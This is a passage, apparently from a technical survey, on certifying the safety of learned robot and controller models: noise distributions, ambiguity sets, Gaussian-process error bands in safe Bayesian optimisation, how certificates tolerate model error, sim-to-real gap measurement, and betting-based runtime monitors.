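Errors can also cluster around several values, called *modes*. For example, a wheeled robot's tyres might grip in 95 per cent of steps and slip in the rest. If the prediction is exact when they grip and off by 1 when they slip, the error has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Regions of one and four standard deviations around the mean both cover the same 95 per cent of errors, so raising σ̄ from 1 to 4 makes certification harder without covering any of the slips.

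*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares Gaussian errors with measured ones on a simulated racing car. The measured errors came from recorded laps and depended on the car's state and recent control inputs. The same controller completed 46 of 50 half-laps safely with Gaussian errors and 38 of 50 with measured ones. The shape of the distribution may not explain the whole difference, because the test with measured errors also made the position of the track edge uncertain.

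If only the mean and standard deviation are known, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of errors beyond k standard deviations to 1/k². Three standard deviations guarantee 89 per cent coverage, and guaranteeing 99.73 per cent takes about 19 standard deviations. Few controllers could tolerate an error region more than six times as wide, so in practice one has to assume something about the distribution's shape or learn it from data.

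### Why Gaussian noise rules out permanent safety

Gaussian noise has *unbounded support*, meaning that errors of any size are possible. If the safe set is bounded and the noise variance does not shrink toward zero, then at every step the noise has at least some fixed probability q > 0 of carrying the state out of the set, whatever the controller does. The probability of staying inside for N steps is therefore at most (1 − q)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

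The argument applies to SiMBL's forward model if its noise is not truncated. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so the predicted standard deviation stays above some positive value throughout a bounded set. The model's state therefore eventually leaves any bounded set, although the real pendulum, which has no noise, may stay in one forever.

The time before the state leaves the safe set depends strongly on σ. For 0.8x + w with σ = 0.1, a run that starts at the target and takes 20 steps a second has at most about a 0.3 per cent chance of leaving within a day. With σ = 0.2, a typical run lasts only several hundred steps. If the noise has a known limit, permanent safety may be possible, because the safe set may then contain the robust invariant set that Wu and colleagues proved necessary for it.

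### Bounded and sub-Gaussian noise

Reed and colleagues argue that bounded noise describes most machines better than a bell curve does, because no physical system can travel an infinite distance in one step and engineers usually filter out extreme measurements. A weaker assumption is that the noise is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve. If R sets the scale of the noise, the chance of an error larger than t is at most 2·exp(−t²/2R²). A range guaranteed to contain 99.73 per cent of errors must then extend 3.6 times R on either side of zero, compared with three standard deviations for an exact Gaussian. Any noise with mean zero and a maximum size of R is sub-Gaussian with scale R, whatever its shape.

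The assumption that the noise is Gaussian is therefore easy to relax, but an assumption about how the noise behaves over time is still needed. The earlier sub-Gaussian error bound for Gaussian processes requires the noise to have sub-Gaussian tails conditional on the past, so its mean given the past must be zero. Even a small constant error violates this condition.

Reed and colleagues derive two bounds on a Gaussian process's prediction error for noise of at most σ_v, which show how much independence can tighten the bound. A Gaussian process predicts with a weighted sum of its observations, so their noise carries over into the prediction. The deterministic bound covers the case where every observation's noise pushes the prediction in the same direction. The probabilistic bound relies on the noise being independent with a mean of zero, so that it partly cancels. If the prediction were a plain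 average of 100 observations, the noise term would be σ_v in the deterministic bound and 0.27σ_v in the probabilistic bound at 95 per cent confidence. Both bounds add the same second term for the error that would remain without noise.

The probabilistic bound holds at each state separately, but the downhill argument needs the error limit to hold at all states at once. Reed and colleagues also give what they call a uniform bound, which applies the largest pointwise bound in a region to every state there. As they state it, however, the probability still applies to one state at a time.

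Someone also has to supply the maximum σ_v. If 5,000 independent recorded errors all stay below some value, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 0.06 per cent of future errors exceed it. Over 100 steps, the chance that at least one error exceeds it could still be up to about 6 per cent. Showing that no error can exceed it requires knowledge of the machine.

### Wasserstein ambiguity sets

One can also keep an estimated distribution and require the certificate to hold for every distribution close to it. These distributions form an *ambiguity set*. Many papers measure closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Shifting every error by 0.05 gives a distance of 0.05, and so does moving 5 per cent of the errors by 1. A set of radius 0.05 can therefore allow for either a small constant bias or occasional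 large errors.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, treat control as a game against an opponent who, at each step, sees the state and control input and then picks the noise distribution from the ambiguity set. This covers a fixed model error that depends on the state and input, as long as the shift it causes is within the set's radius. The noise must also lie within known limits.

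They tested the method on a room heater that had to bring the temperature into a target range within 12 steps. The true noise was uniform between −0.12 and 0.12 degrees, and the controller had to succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 from every starting point they tested. With five noise samples and a radius of 0.05, all 100 controllers met this requirement. Of 100 controllers built by treating the five samples as the exact noise distribution, 66 met it. With 40 samples, all 100 controllers met it using a radius of 0.005, compared with 86 of the 100 that treated the samples as exact.

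The guarantee alone does not explain these results. For 40 draws from this uniform distribution, the average distance between the samples and the true distribution is about 0.012, more than twice the radius, so the true distribution was usually outside the ambiguity set. Chen and colleagues note that the theory relies on a correct set and does not guarantee the 100 per cent result.

In another of their tests, one controller's certificate used a radius of 0.1 around five samples, and the other's used 0.01. Both controllers were certified to stay safe over 40 steps with probability 0.9, and in simulation they did so in 99.3 and 91.8 per cent of runs respectively. This test measures the distance between distributions by the root mean square of the distances moved, instead of their average. Five equally weighted points cannot come closer than about 0.3 to the true distribution, because each has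 to represent a fifth of a distribution spread over a range five units wide. Both radii were therefore too small for the 0.9 guarantee to apply, although they still seem to have made the controllers cautious enough to reach that level in simulation.

Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, calculate the radius that a set around the samples needs in order to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. They observe that earlier planners of this type set the radius by hand, and suggest this may be because calculating it requires so many samples and so much computation. Their own test on a linear system with four state variables used 100 million samples, which a simulator can supply but a real machine hardly could. In four dimensions, halving the distance between the samples and the true distribution typically takes 16 times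 as many samples. To reduce the data needed, they learn separate sets for the quantities that matter, such as the robot's position in two dimensions.

The method assumes linear dynamics, independent noise and known bounds on the noise. It also limits the chance of a collision at each step, not over the whole path. If the limit were 1 per cent per step, the union bound for a 100-step path would be 100 per cent, so it would not limit the chance of a collision somewhere on the path.

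Cherenson and colleagues apply an ambiguity set to the entire sequence of errors in a run, so it includes sequences whose errors depend on each other. They use a stricter distance, under which no sequence may move by more than a radius β. Their method is a *safety filter*, which lets a fast controller drive for as long as a cautious backup controller could still take over safely. At each moment, the filter goes through these steps:

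1. For each possible switching time, simulate many runs with errors from the estimated distribution.
2. Count a run as a failure if its smallest safety margin is at most L·β, where L limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the errors.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from the count, and choose the latest switching time whose bound is low enough.

Every true error sequence has a simulated counterpart at most β away, so the extra margin L·β makes up for not knowing the true distribution. But a persistent error can reach the limit β quickly. If the distance is Euclidean, an error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps is 0.1 away from no error.

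In 25 simulated runs of a simple vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles, the filter kept 96 per cent of runs safe. Four other methods kept between 4 and 28 per cent safe, counting a run as unsafe if the method found no solution. On the racing car with measured errors, the filter raised the share of safe half-laps from 76 to 92 per cent and lowered the average speed by less than 2 per cent. But on the simple vehicle, making the filter more cautious by raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

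The guarantee requires a known β, a valid L and a backup controller with its own proof of safety. For the racing car, Cherenson and colleagues estimated L from 100 laps and used a hand-designed, unverified backup controller. The stated confidence applies to each decision separately, so at 90 per cent confidence the union bound gives no guarantee after ten decisions unless the permitted error shrinks over time.

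### Certificates from recorded disturbances

One can also build a certificate directly from recorded disturbances, without estimating their distribution. Wu and colleagues' finite-time method assumes that the system's equations are known and searches for a function h that is positive only inside the safe set. From every safe state, and for each recorded disturbance, h at the next state must be at least a fixed fraction of its current value. The state then remains where h is positive. With enough recordings, a new disturbance satisfies the condition with probability at least 1 − ε, at a chosen confidence. Wu and colleagues point out that some earlier sample-based proofs take a bound that holds for one fixed function and apply it to a function chosen using the data, which needs further justification.

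The certified probability falls with each step. With ε = 0.03, it is 97 per cent for one step, 74 per cent for ten and 5 per cent for 100. The infinite-time method of Wu and colleagues stops the decline by requiring h to grow until the state reaches a robust invariant set. The state then stays in the set forever, so only the steps before it enters lower the probability.

In one of their examples, each step multiplies the distance r from the target by

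0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d,

where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1 and the safe region extends to r = 1. A worst-case analysis has to allow for d = 1 at every step, so r grows unless r² is at most 0.1. The largest robust invariant set therefore fills only 10 per cent of the safe region. The disturbance in the example almost never comes close to 1, as its standard deviation is about 0.07. Using recorded disturbances, Wu and colleagues certified 87 per cent of the region. The probability is at least 0.97 for states that need one step to reach the invariant set and 0.63 for those that need 15.

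These probabilities are still low for this system. Even from the edge of the safe region, the state can leave only if d is above 0.36, about five standard deviations from zero, so nearly all runs stay safe. The certificate's guarantee is weaker because it does not use the shape of the distribution.

Another example draws the disturbance from a heavy-tailed distribution, a Student's t with five degrees of freedom, truncated at 0.5 on either side. The worst-case method certified 80 per cent of the safe region and the sample-based method 94 per cent. In simulation, the one-step condition held at least 99.6 per cent of the time at every state tested, above the guaranteed 97 per cent.

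The number of recordings required is given by a formula like the one for fitted certificates in the discussion of sampling. For the first example, with ε = 0.03, 99.9 per cent confidence and a polynomial h with 15 coefficients, the formula gives 1,528 recordings. The recordings must be independent draws from one fixed distribution with known limits, and future disturbances must come from the same distribution.

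A learned forward model does not provide such recordings. The closest substitute is the difference between each measured next state and the model's prediction, but in a deterministic system these differences are model error and depend on the state and input. If the error is constant within each run, ten runs give only ten independent draws, even if they contain 1,528 recorded steps. With ten draws, the formula gives an ε above 1, which guarantees nothing. Counting whole runs as samples, as Rickard and colleagues do, avoids the problem if the runs are independent, but it requires many more runs.

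## When verification passes on a wrong model

A certificate can pass verification and still be false if the forward model's errors are larger than the check allowed for. The best measurements of how often this happens come from Gaussian processes with the multiplier β = 2, the value Berkenkamp and colleagues used in their pendulum experiment.

### Error bands that are too narrow

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2. Each had a norm of 10, where the norm measures a function's complexity relative to the kernel and appears in the Gaussian-process error bound. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy observations, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the band μ ± 2σ contained the function over the whole interval. On average, the band failed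 to contain the whole function for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

Across functions, the count had a standard deviation of 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average, so the band must have missed some functions nearly every time and others almost never. This is likely because all the observations came from between 0 and 1, a quarter of the interval. Far from the data, the band extends 2 above and below zero, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10, so more data from the same quarter would not have helped.

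Narrow bands matter in practice because some algorithms, such as SafeOpt, rely on them to decide what to try on a real machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, describe using SafeOpt to tune a controller. The function's input is a controller setting, its value is the measured performance, and a setting is unsafe if performance falls below a limit. To judge a new setting, SafeOpt takes the lower edge of the band at a setting already considered safe and subtracts the most that performance could drop between the two, given a bound on how fast it can change. It tries the new setting only if the result is above the limit.

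Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with β = 2 on 100 functions, 10,000 times each. On average, 3.95 per cent of runs tried an unsafe setting, but on the worst function 28.62 per cent did. They compared these results with several other safety rules, using the same number of runs per function. In the table, final performance is how far the best setting found had moved from the safety limit towards the best possible value.

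| Safety rule | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Corrected band, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Corrected band, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Corrected band, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
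| Lipschitz limit only | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The corrected band uses

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where B, R and K are the norm limit, noise scale and kernel matrix from the earlier formulas, and λ is the noise variance set in the Gaussian process (here below 1). The determinant comes straight from the data and replaces the information term Γ. With B = 10, β is above 10, so the band is more than five times as wide as with β = 2. It gave no violations in a million runs, but in almost a third of them the algorithm never got started.

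B still has to come from somewhere. Setting it to a quarter of the true norm brought violations back, and doubling it stopped two thirds of the runs from starting. The kernel has to be right too. In a test with a length scale four times too long, violations returned even though the algorithm had the true norm. (Fiedler and colleagues give 12.57 per cent of all runs for this test but only 9.43 per cent for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

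Their alternative takes the band out of the safety rule altogether. Suppose performance changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings, and measurement noise is never larger than E. If a setting gives a measured performance y, then every setting within a distance d of it is safe as long as

y − E − L·d ≥ h,

where h is the safety limit. With L = 2, E = 0.1, h = 0 and a measurement of 0.7, all settings within 0.3 are safe. The Gaussian process now only chooses which of the safe settings to try next, so a band that is too narrow can waste trials but cannot cause a violation.

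This rule had the best final performance in the table, but Fiedler and colleagues had calculated its L from the test function itself and added 10 per cent. On a real machine, L would have to come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, because estimating it by trial requires trials already known to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem needs a similar constant for the dynamics. Engineers can at least interpret a limit on how fast something changes, but nobody has a reliable way to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a limit on the norm.

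### Estimating the norm from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates B while the algorithm is running. The researchers generate many random functions that fit the observations so far and have norms they can calculate, then set B to one of the largest norms. With confidence 1 − κ, this B is at least as large as the true norm with probability 1 − γ. For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, their formula requires about 130 random functions. A neural network also predicts the norm, but its prediction can only raise B, so the guarantee does not depend on it. They used the method to tune a controller on a real inverted pendulum.

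The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. But the true function is fixed, and the user chooses how large the generated functions' random coefficients can be. If the true function is much rougher than the generated ones, B is too low, and generating more functions doesn't fix this. The method therefore requires an assumption about a distribution instead of a single number, which may be easier to make but is still at least as hard to check.

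A better-founded method is available when the function is noise-free and safe to evaluate anywhere. The smallest-norm function that passes through a set of samples is easy to compute, and its norm never exceeds that of the true function. As the samples become denser, this lower bound rises towards the true norm. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) prove how fast it must rise for certain kernels, provided the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They fit a curve of that form to the computed norms and use the value where it levels out as their estimate of the true norm.

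In tests on simple functions, the estimates were very accurate. For sin(2πx) with one kernel, the true norm was 21.192 and the estimate was 21.190. A second version of the method, which aims for an upper bound, gave 21.288. Wenzel and colleagues say that this version always gave an upper bound in the tests where they knew the true norm, but their table has one exception among 16 cases, where the result is too low by 0.00007. The shortfall is tiny, but it fits their description of the algorithms as "to some extent heuristic", since the theorem describes the limit as the gaps between samples shrink to zero, which no real data set reaches.

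The control example from Wenzel and colleagues shows where the method is useful. A predictive controller for a chemical reactor solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long, so engineers replace it with a fast approximation and need to know how large the approximation error can be. The method samples the original controller, which is software, so the sampling doesn't put a reactor at risk. Wenzel and colleagues estimated a norm of about 46, and the resulting error band around an approximation built from 50 samples contained the controller's true output at every point of a fine grid. The method is harder to apply to the dynamics of an unfamiliar machine, because measurements are noisy and some states are too dangerous to visit. It also needs a dense grid, which limits it to a few variables.

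### When a certificate survives model error

A certificate can remain valid despite an error in the model. Suppose that on the model the expected value of V falls by at least s in each step, and that replacing the model with the real system changes the expected next value of V by at most Δ. On the real system, the expected value of V then falls by at least s − Δ, so the guarantee still holds if Δ is smaller than s. This tolerance for model error is also why a range of noise scales gave a correct pass in the cubic system.

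How much slack a certificate has depends on its shape as well as on the system. Take the earlier system 0.8x + w, where w has a standard deviation of 0.1, the safe region is |x| ≤ 1, and a run starts at 0 and lasts 100 steps. Suppose the mean prediction may be off by up to b at every step, in whichever direction does most harm. The certified probabilities for two barrier functions are:

| Barrier function | b = 0 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.02 |
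|---|---|---|---|
| exp(16x² − 16) | 0.99999 | 0.9996 | 0 |
| exp(10x² − 10) | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9991 |

The steeper function guarantees a higher probability of safety when the model is exact, but it gives no guarantee when the constant model error b is 0.02, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The system is still very safe with that error, which shifts the state by only 0.1. Choosing the certificate that guarantees the highest probability of safety on the model can therefore be a mistake if the model is slightly wrong.

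Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, work out the condition for systems with finitely many states. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The controller is fixed, and the certificate V must fall by at least ε′ on average at every state outside the target, which proves that the system eventually reaches the target with probability one. Let B be the largest value of V, and let η be the sum of all the absolute differences between the model's transition probabilities and the true ones. The expected next value of V can then differ by at most Bη, so V still falls by at least

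ε′ − Bη

on the real system, and the certificate transfers if η < ε′/B.

For V they use the expected number of steps to the target, which falls by exactly one per step on the model. They then changed the transition probabilities slightly to create a "true" system and compared the guaranteed decrease with the actual one. Five of their seven examples were:

| System | Largest V (B) | Model error (η) | Guaranteed decrease | Actual smallest decrease |
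|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Cycle, 10% chance of moving forward | 20 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Cycle with one 1% bottleneck | 82.5 | 0.02 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle, 1% chance of moving forward | 200 | 0.0167 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 states | 10,667 | 0.01 | −105.7 | 0.96 |

The certificate remained valid in all seven systems, although the condition held in only four. The condition is pessimistic because a rare transition makes the expected time to the target long, so V is large, and the formula multiplies that large value by errors that may occur elsewhere. A tighter bound easily removes part of this pessimism. Each state's transition probabilities sum to one in both models, so any probability added to one next state comes from another, and the expected value of V can change by at most Bη/2. With this bound, the guaranteed decrease for the bottleneck system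 becomes 0.175 and its certificate transfers, but the last two systems would still fail the condition. The table shows only one change per system, and a different change of the same size might have broken the certificate.

Using the theorem requires an upper limit on η, and Akshay and colleagues prove that samples alone cannot provide one good enough for every system. If the only route to the target is a transition that occurs once in a thousand tries, it takes about 4,600 tries to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing it. If it occurs once in a million, it takes about 4.6 million. Someone who does not know how rare the transition might be cannot know when to stop sampling. A known lower limit on all nonzero transition probabilities solves this in principle. But if that limit is 0.1 and the target can be five transitions away, their formula requires η below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The error of an estimated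 frequency falls with the square root of the number of samples, so reaching that accuracy would take on the order of 10¹⁴ samples.

*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar theorem for controllers that steer the whole probability distribution of the state towards a target distribution. V is now itself an estimate, computed on the learned model. If it falls by σ(d) there, where d is the distance from the target, then the exact V falls on the real system by at least

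σ(d) − (Δ_f + 2Δ_U).

Δ_f is the effect of predicting the wrong next distribution, and Δ_U is the largest difference between the estimated V and the exact one. Δ_U counts twice because a decrease is the difference between two values of V, each of which may be wrong. With σ(d) = 0.2d, Δ_f = 0.01 and Δ_U = 0.005, the decrease is certain only where d is above 0.1. The theorem doesn't establish what happens within that distance, much as with an ultimate bound. The theorem also assumes that the operating region is invariant under the real system. A safety guarantee would have to prove this, so the theorem is more useful for showing convergence.

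A certificate can also account for possible model errors from the start. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, do this for systems with unknown parameters, such as a damping coefficient known only to lie in some range. They add the parameter to the state as a variable that never changes and look for an ordinary certificate for the enlarged system. If one exists, the guarantee holds for every value in the range. The fixed parameter represents a persistent error, which independent noise does not. Their algorithms require polynomial equations, and the controller they find may depend on the parameter. An engineer who does not know the parameter's value would need to look for a controller that does not depend on it.

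### Changes confined to a known region

All these results require the model to be nearly right everywhere. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) consider a model that is exactly right except in one known region, where it may be completely wrong, for example because someone has spilled water on part of a warehouse floor. They start from a reach-avoid supermartingale C that, before the change, guaranteed that the robot would reach its target safely with probability ρ.

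The probability that such a function ever climbs to some value c is at most 1/c. If C is at least c throughout the changed region, the robot therefore enters that region with at most that probability. Even if every such visit ends badly, the robot still succeeds with probability at least

min(ρ, 1 − 1/inf C),

where inf C is the lowest value of C in the changed region. In their example, a robot has to go from one room to the next, with a certified probability of 0.88, when a nearby room becomes unusable. The guarantee falls to 0.70, which corresponds to a lowest value of about 3.3 in that room. If the lowest value is below 1, no guarantee survives.

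The formula uses no information about the new behaviour in the region. Lutz and colleagues also prove that this certificate cannot support a higher figure without that information, because the robot might get stuck there. A different certificate might do better. Training tends to leave C lower than necessary in places the robot rarely visits, because the original task did not require it to be high there.

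The method is most useful when the robot has alternative routes. In a nine-room warehouse with a separate certified controller for each move between rooms, the original route went through the room with the spill, so its guarantee dropped to zero. Another route still had a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34. Averaged over seven different changed rooms, the best remaining route had a guarantee of 0.38, compared with 0.20 when new certificates were trained from scratch and 0.42 when retraining started from the old ones. Training a single certificate from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, and Lutz and colleagues' calculation was roughly a thousand times faster.

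With a learned forward model, the engineer doesn't know where the model is wrong. One could mark every state far from the training data as a changed region and apply the same formula. That would replace the doubtful error estimate in those states with the assumption that anything can happen there. The model would still have to be right in the remaining states, or wrong by less than the certificate's slack.

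### Measuring the gap between model and machine

The model's error has to be measured at some point. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) draw N random pairs of a state and a control input, apply each to both the machine and the simulator, and record how far apart the two end up. They take the largest distance as the estimated gap. By the same formula as for passing samples, 300 pairs give 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of further pairs from the same distribution would produce a larger one.

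They tried this on a four-legged robot and on small wheeled robots, using a model of both that includes only position, heading and speed. For the four-legged robot, one step of this model lasts a tenth of a second and covers 100 steps of the robot's own control loop, so the measured gap includes everything the legs and the low-level controller do in that time. They then added random errors no larger than the measured gap to the simulator and tested the controller there over many random runs. When they transferred the controller to the robots, it performed similarly without further tuning.

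Like the sampled check, the guarantee for the gap covers only one step from a randomly drawn pair, not the states that a controller visits. The simulated runs also draw a new error at each step, uniformly from the permitted range, while a real model error tends to repeat. In the system 0.8x + w, a constant error of the largest permitted size displaces the state about five times as far as these independent errors typically do. A controller can therefore pass thousands of simulated runs that never include the error that matters most, even though that error is within the measured gap. Adding runs that hold the error constant throughout, in several directions, would take little extra work.

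Gaps measured from single steps and transition probabilities estimated from logs also rely on the *Markov assumption*, that the next state depends only on the current state and input. The assumption fails if the next state also depends on something the log doesn't record. For example, a pendulum's motor might weaken as it heats up, but the log might contain only angle, speed and torque, not temperature.

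One can detect this from logs by taking all the steps that begin in the same state with the same input, grouping them by what happened just before, and comparing what happened next. Suppose a transition to a fault state follows in 10 per cent of 500 cases after heavy use and in 2 per cent of 500 cases after rest. The difference is more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that ignores the history estimates 6 per cent, which is too low after heavy use and too high after rest, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

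After heavy use, the differences in the transition probabilities from this state alone add up to at least 0.08. Under Akshay and colleagues' condition, that is too much for a certificate with ε′ = 1 and a largest value of 20. The fix is to add the missing information, such as the motor's temperature or recent torque, to the state and estimate the model again. This kind of test can refute the assumption but not confirm it, because the relevant history may be something nobody thought to compare.

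### Monitoring during operation

Even careful measurements come from before the controller goes into use. A monitor can keep testing the model's claims while the machine runs, and a natural way to do so is to bet against them. Take the claim that the predicted region misses the true next state with probability at most 1 per cent at each step, whatever happened before. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each miss it multiplies the wealth by 5, and after each hit by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If misses occur 1 per cent of the time, the average factor is exactly

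0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1,

and if they are rarer it is below 1. While the claim is true, the wealth is therefore a supermartingale, and the inequality behind the formula of Lutz and colleagues applies to it as well. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

For δ = 0.01, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100. Three misses in a row are enough, since 5³ is 125. The 1 per cent limit on false alarms covers the entire run, however long, so the operator can check the wealth after every step. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test would eventually produce a false alarm.

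At a true miss rate of 5 per cent, the alarm typically sounds after about 110 steps. At 2 per cent, the claim is still false, but the wealth tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. A more cautious bet that only doubles the wealth after a miss would detect this rate too, after about 1,200 steps. The time to detect an error therefore depends on which errors the bet was designed for.

The same method can test a barrier function's condition directly. The claim is now that B rises by at most β on average, and after each step the monitor multiplies its wealth by

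1 + k · [B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t)) − β].

It chooses the stake k before the step, between 0 and 1/(B(x(t)) + β), so that the wealth cannot become negative. In the earlier case, the prediction for 0.8x + w is too low by 0.21 at every step, and the state leaves the safe region at the 14th. With the steeper exponential barrier and half the largest permitted stake, the wealth passes 100 after the fifth step, when the state is at 0.71. A backup controller would then have nine steps to take over.

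An alarm is strong evidence that the claim is false somewhere along the path the machine has taken. It does not identify the cause, and the controller may still be safe, as with other violations of a certificate's condition. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the monitor tests only the states the machine visits. A controller that keeps the pendulum close to upright can run for months without an alarm while the model is badly wrong near the edge of the certified set. The first hard push would take the pendulum there, and the monitor would then have only a few steps to collect evidence.
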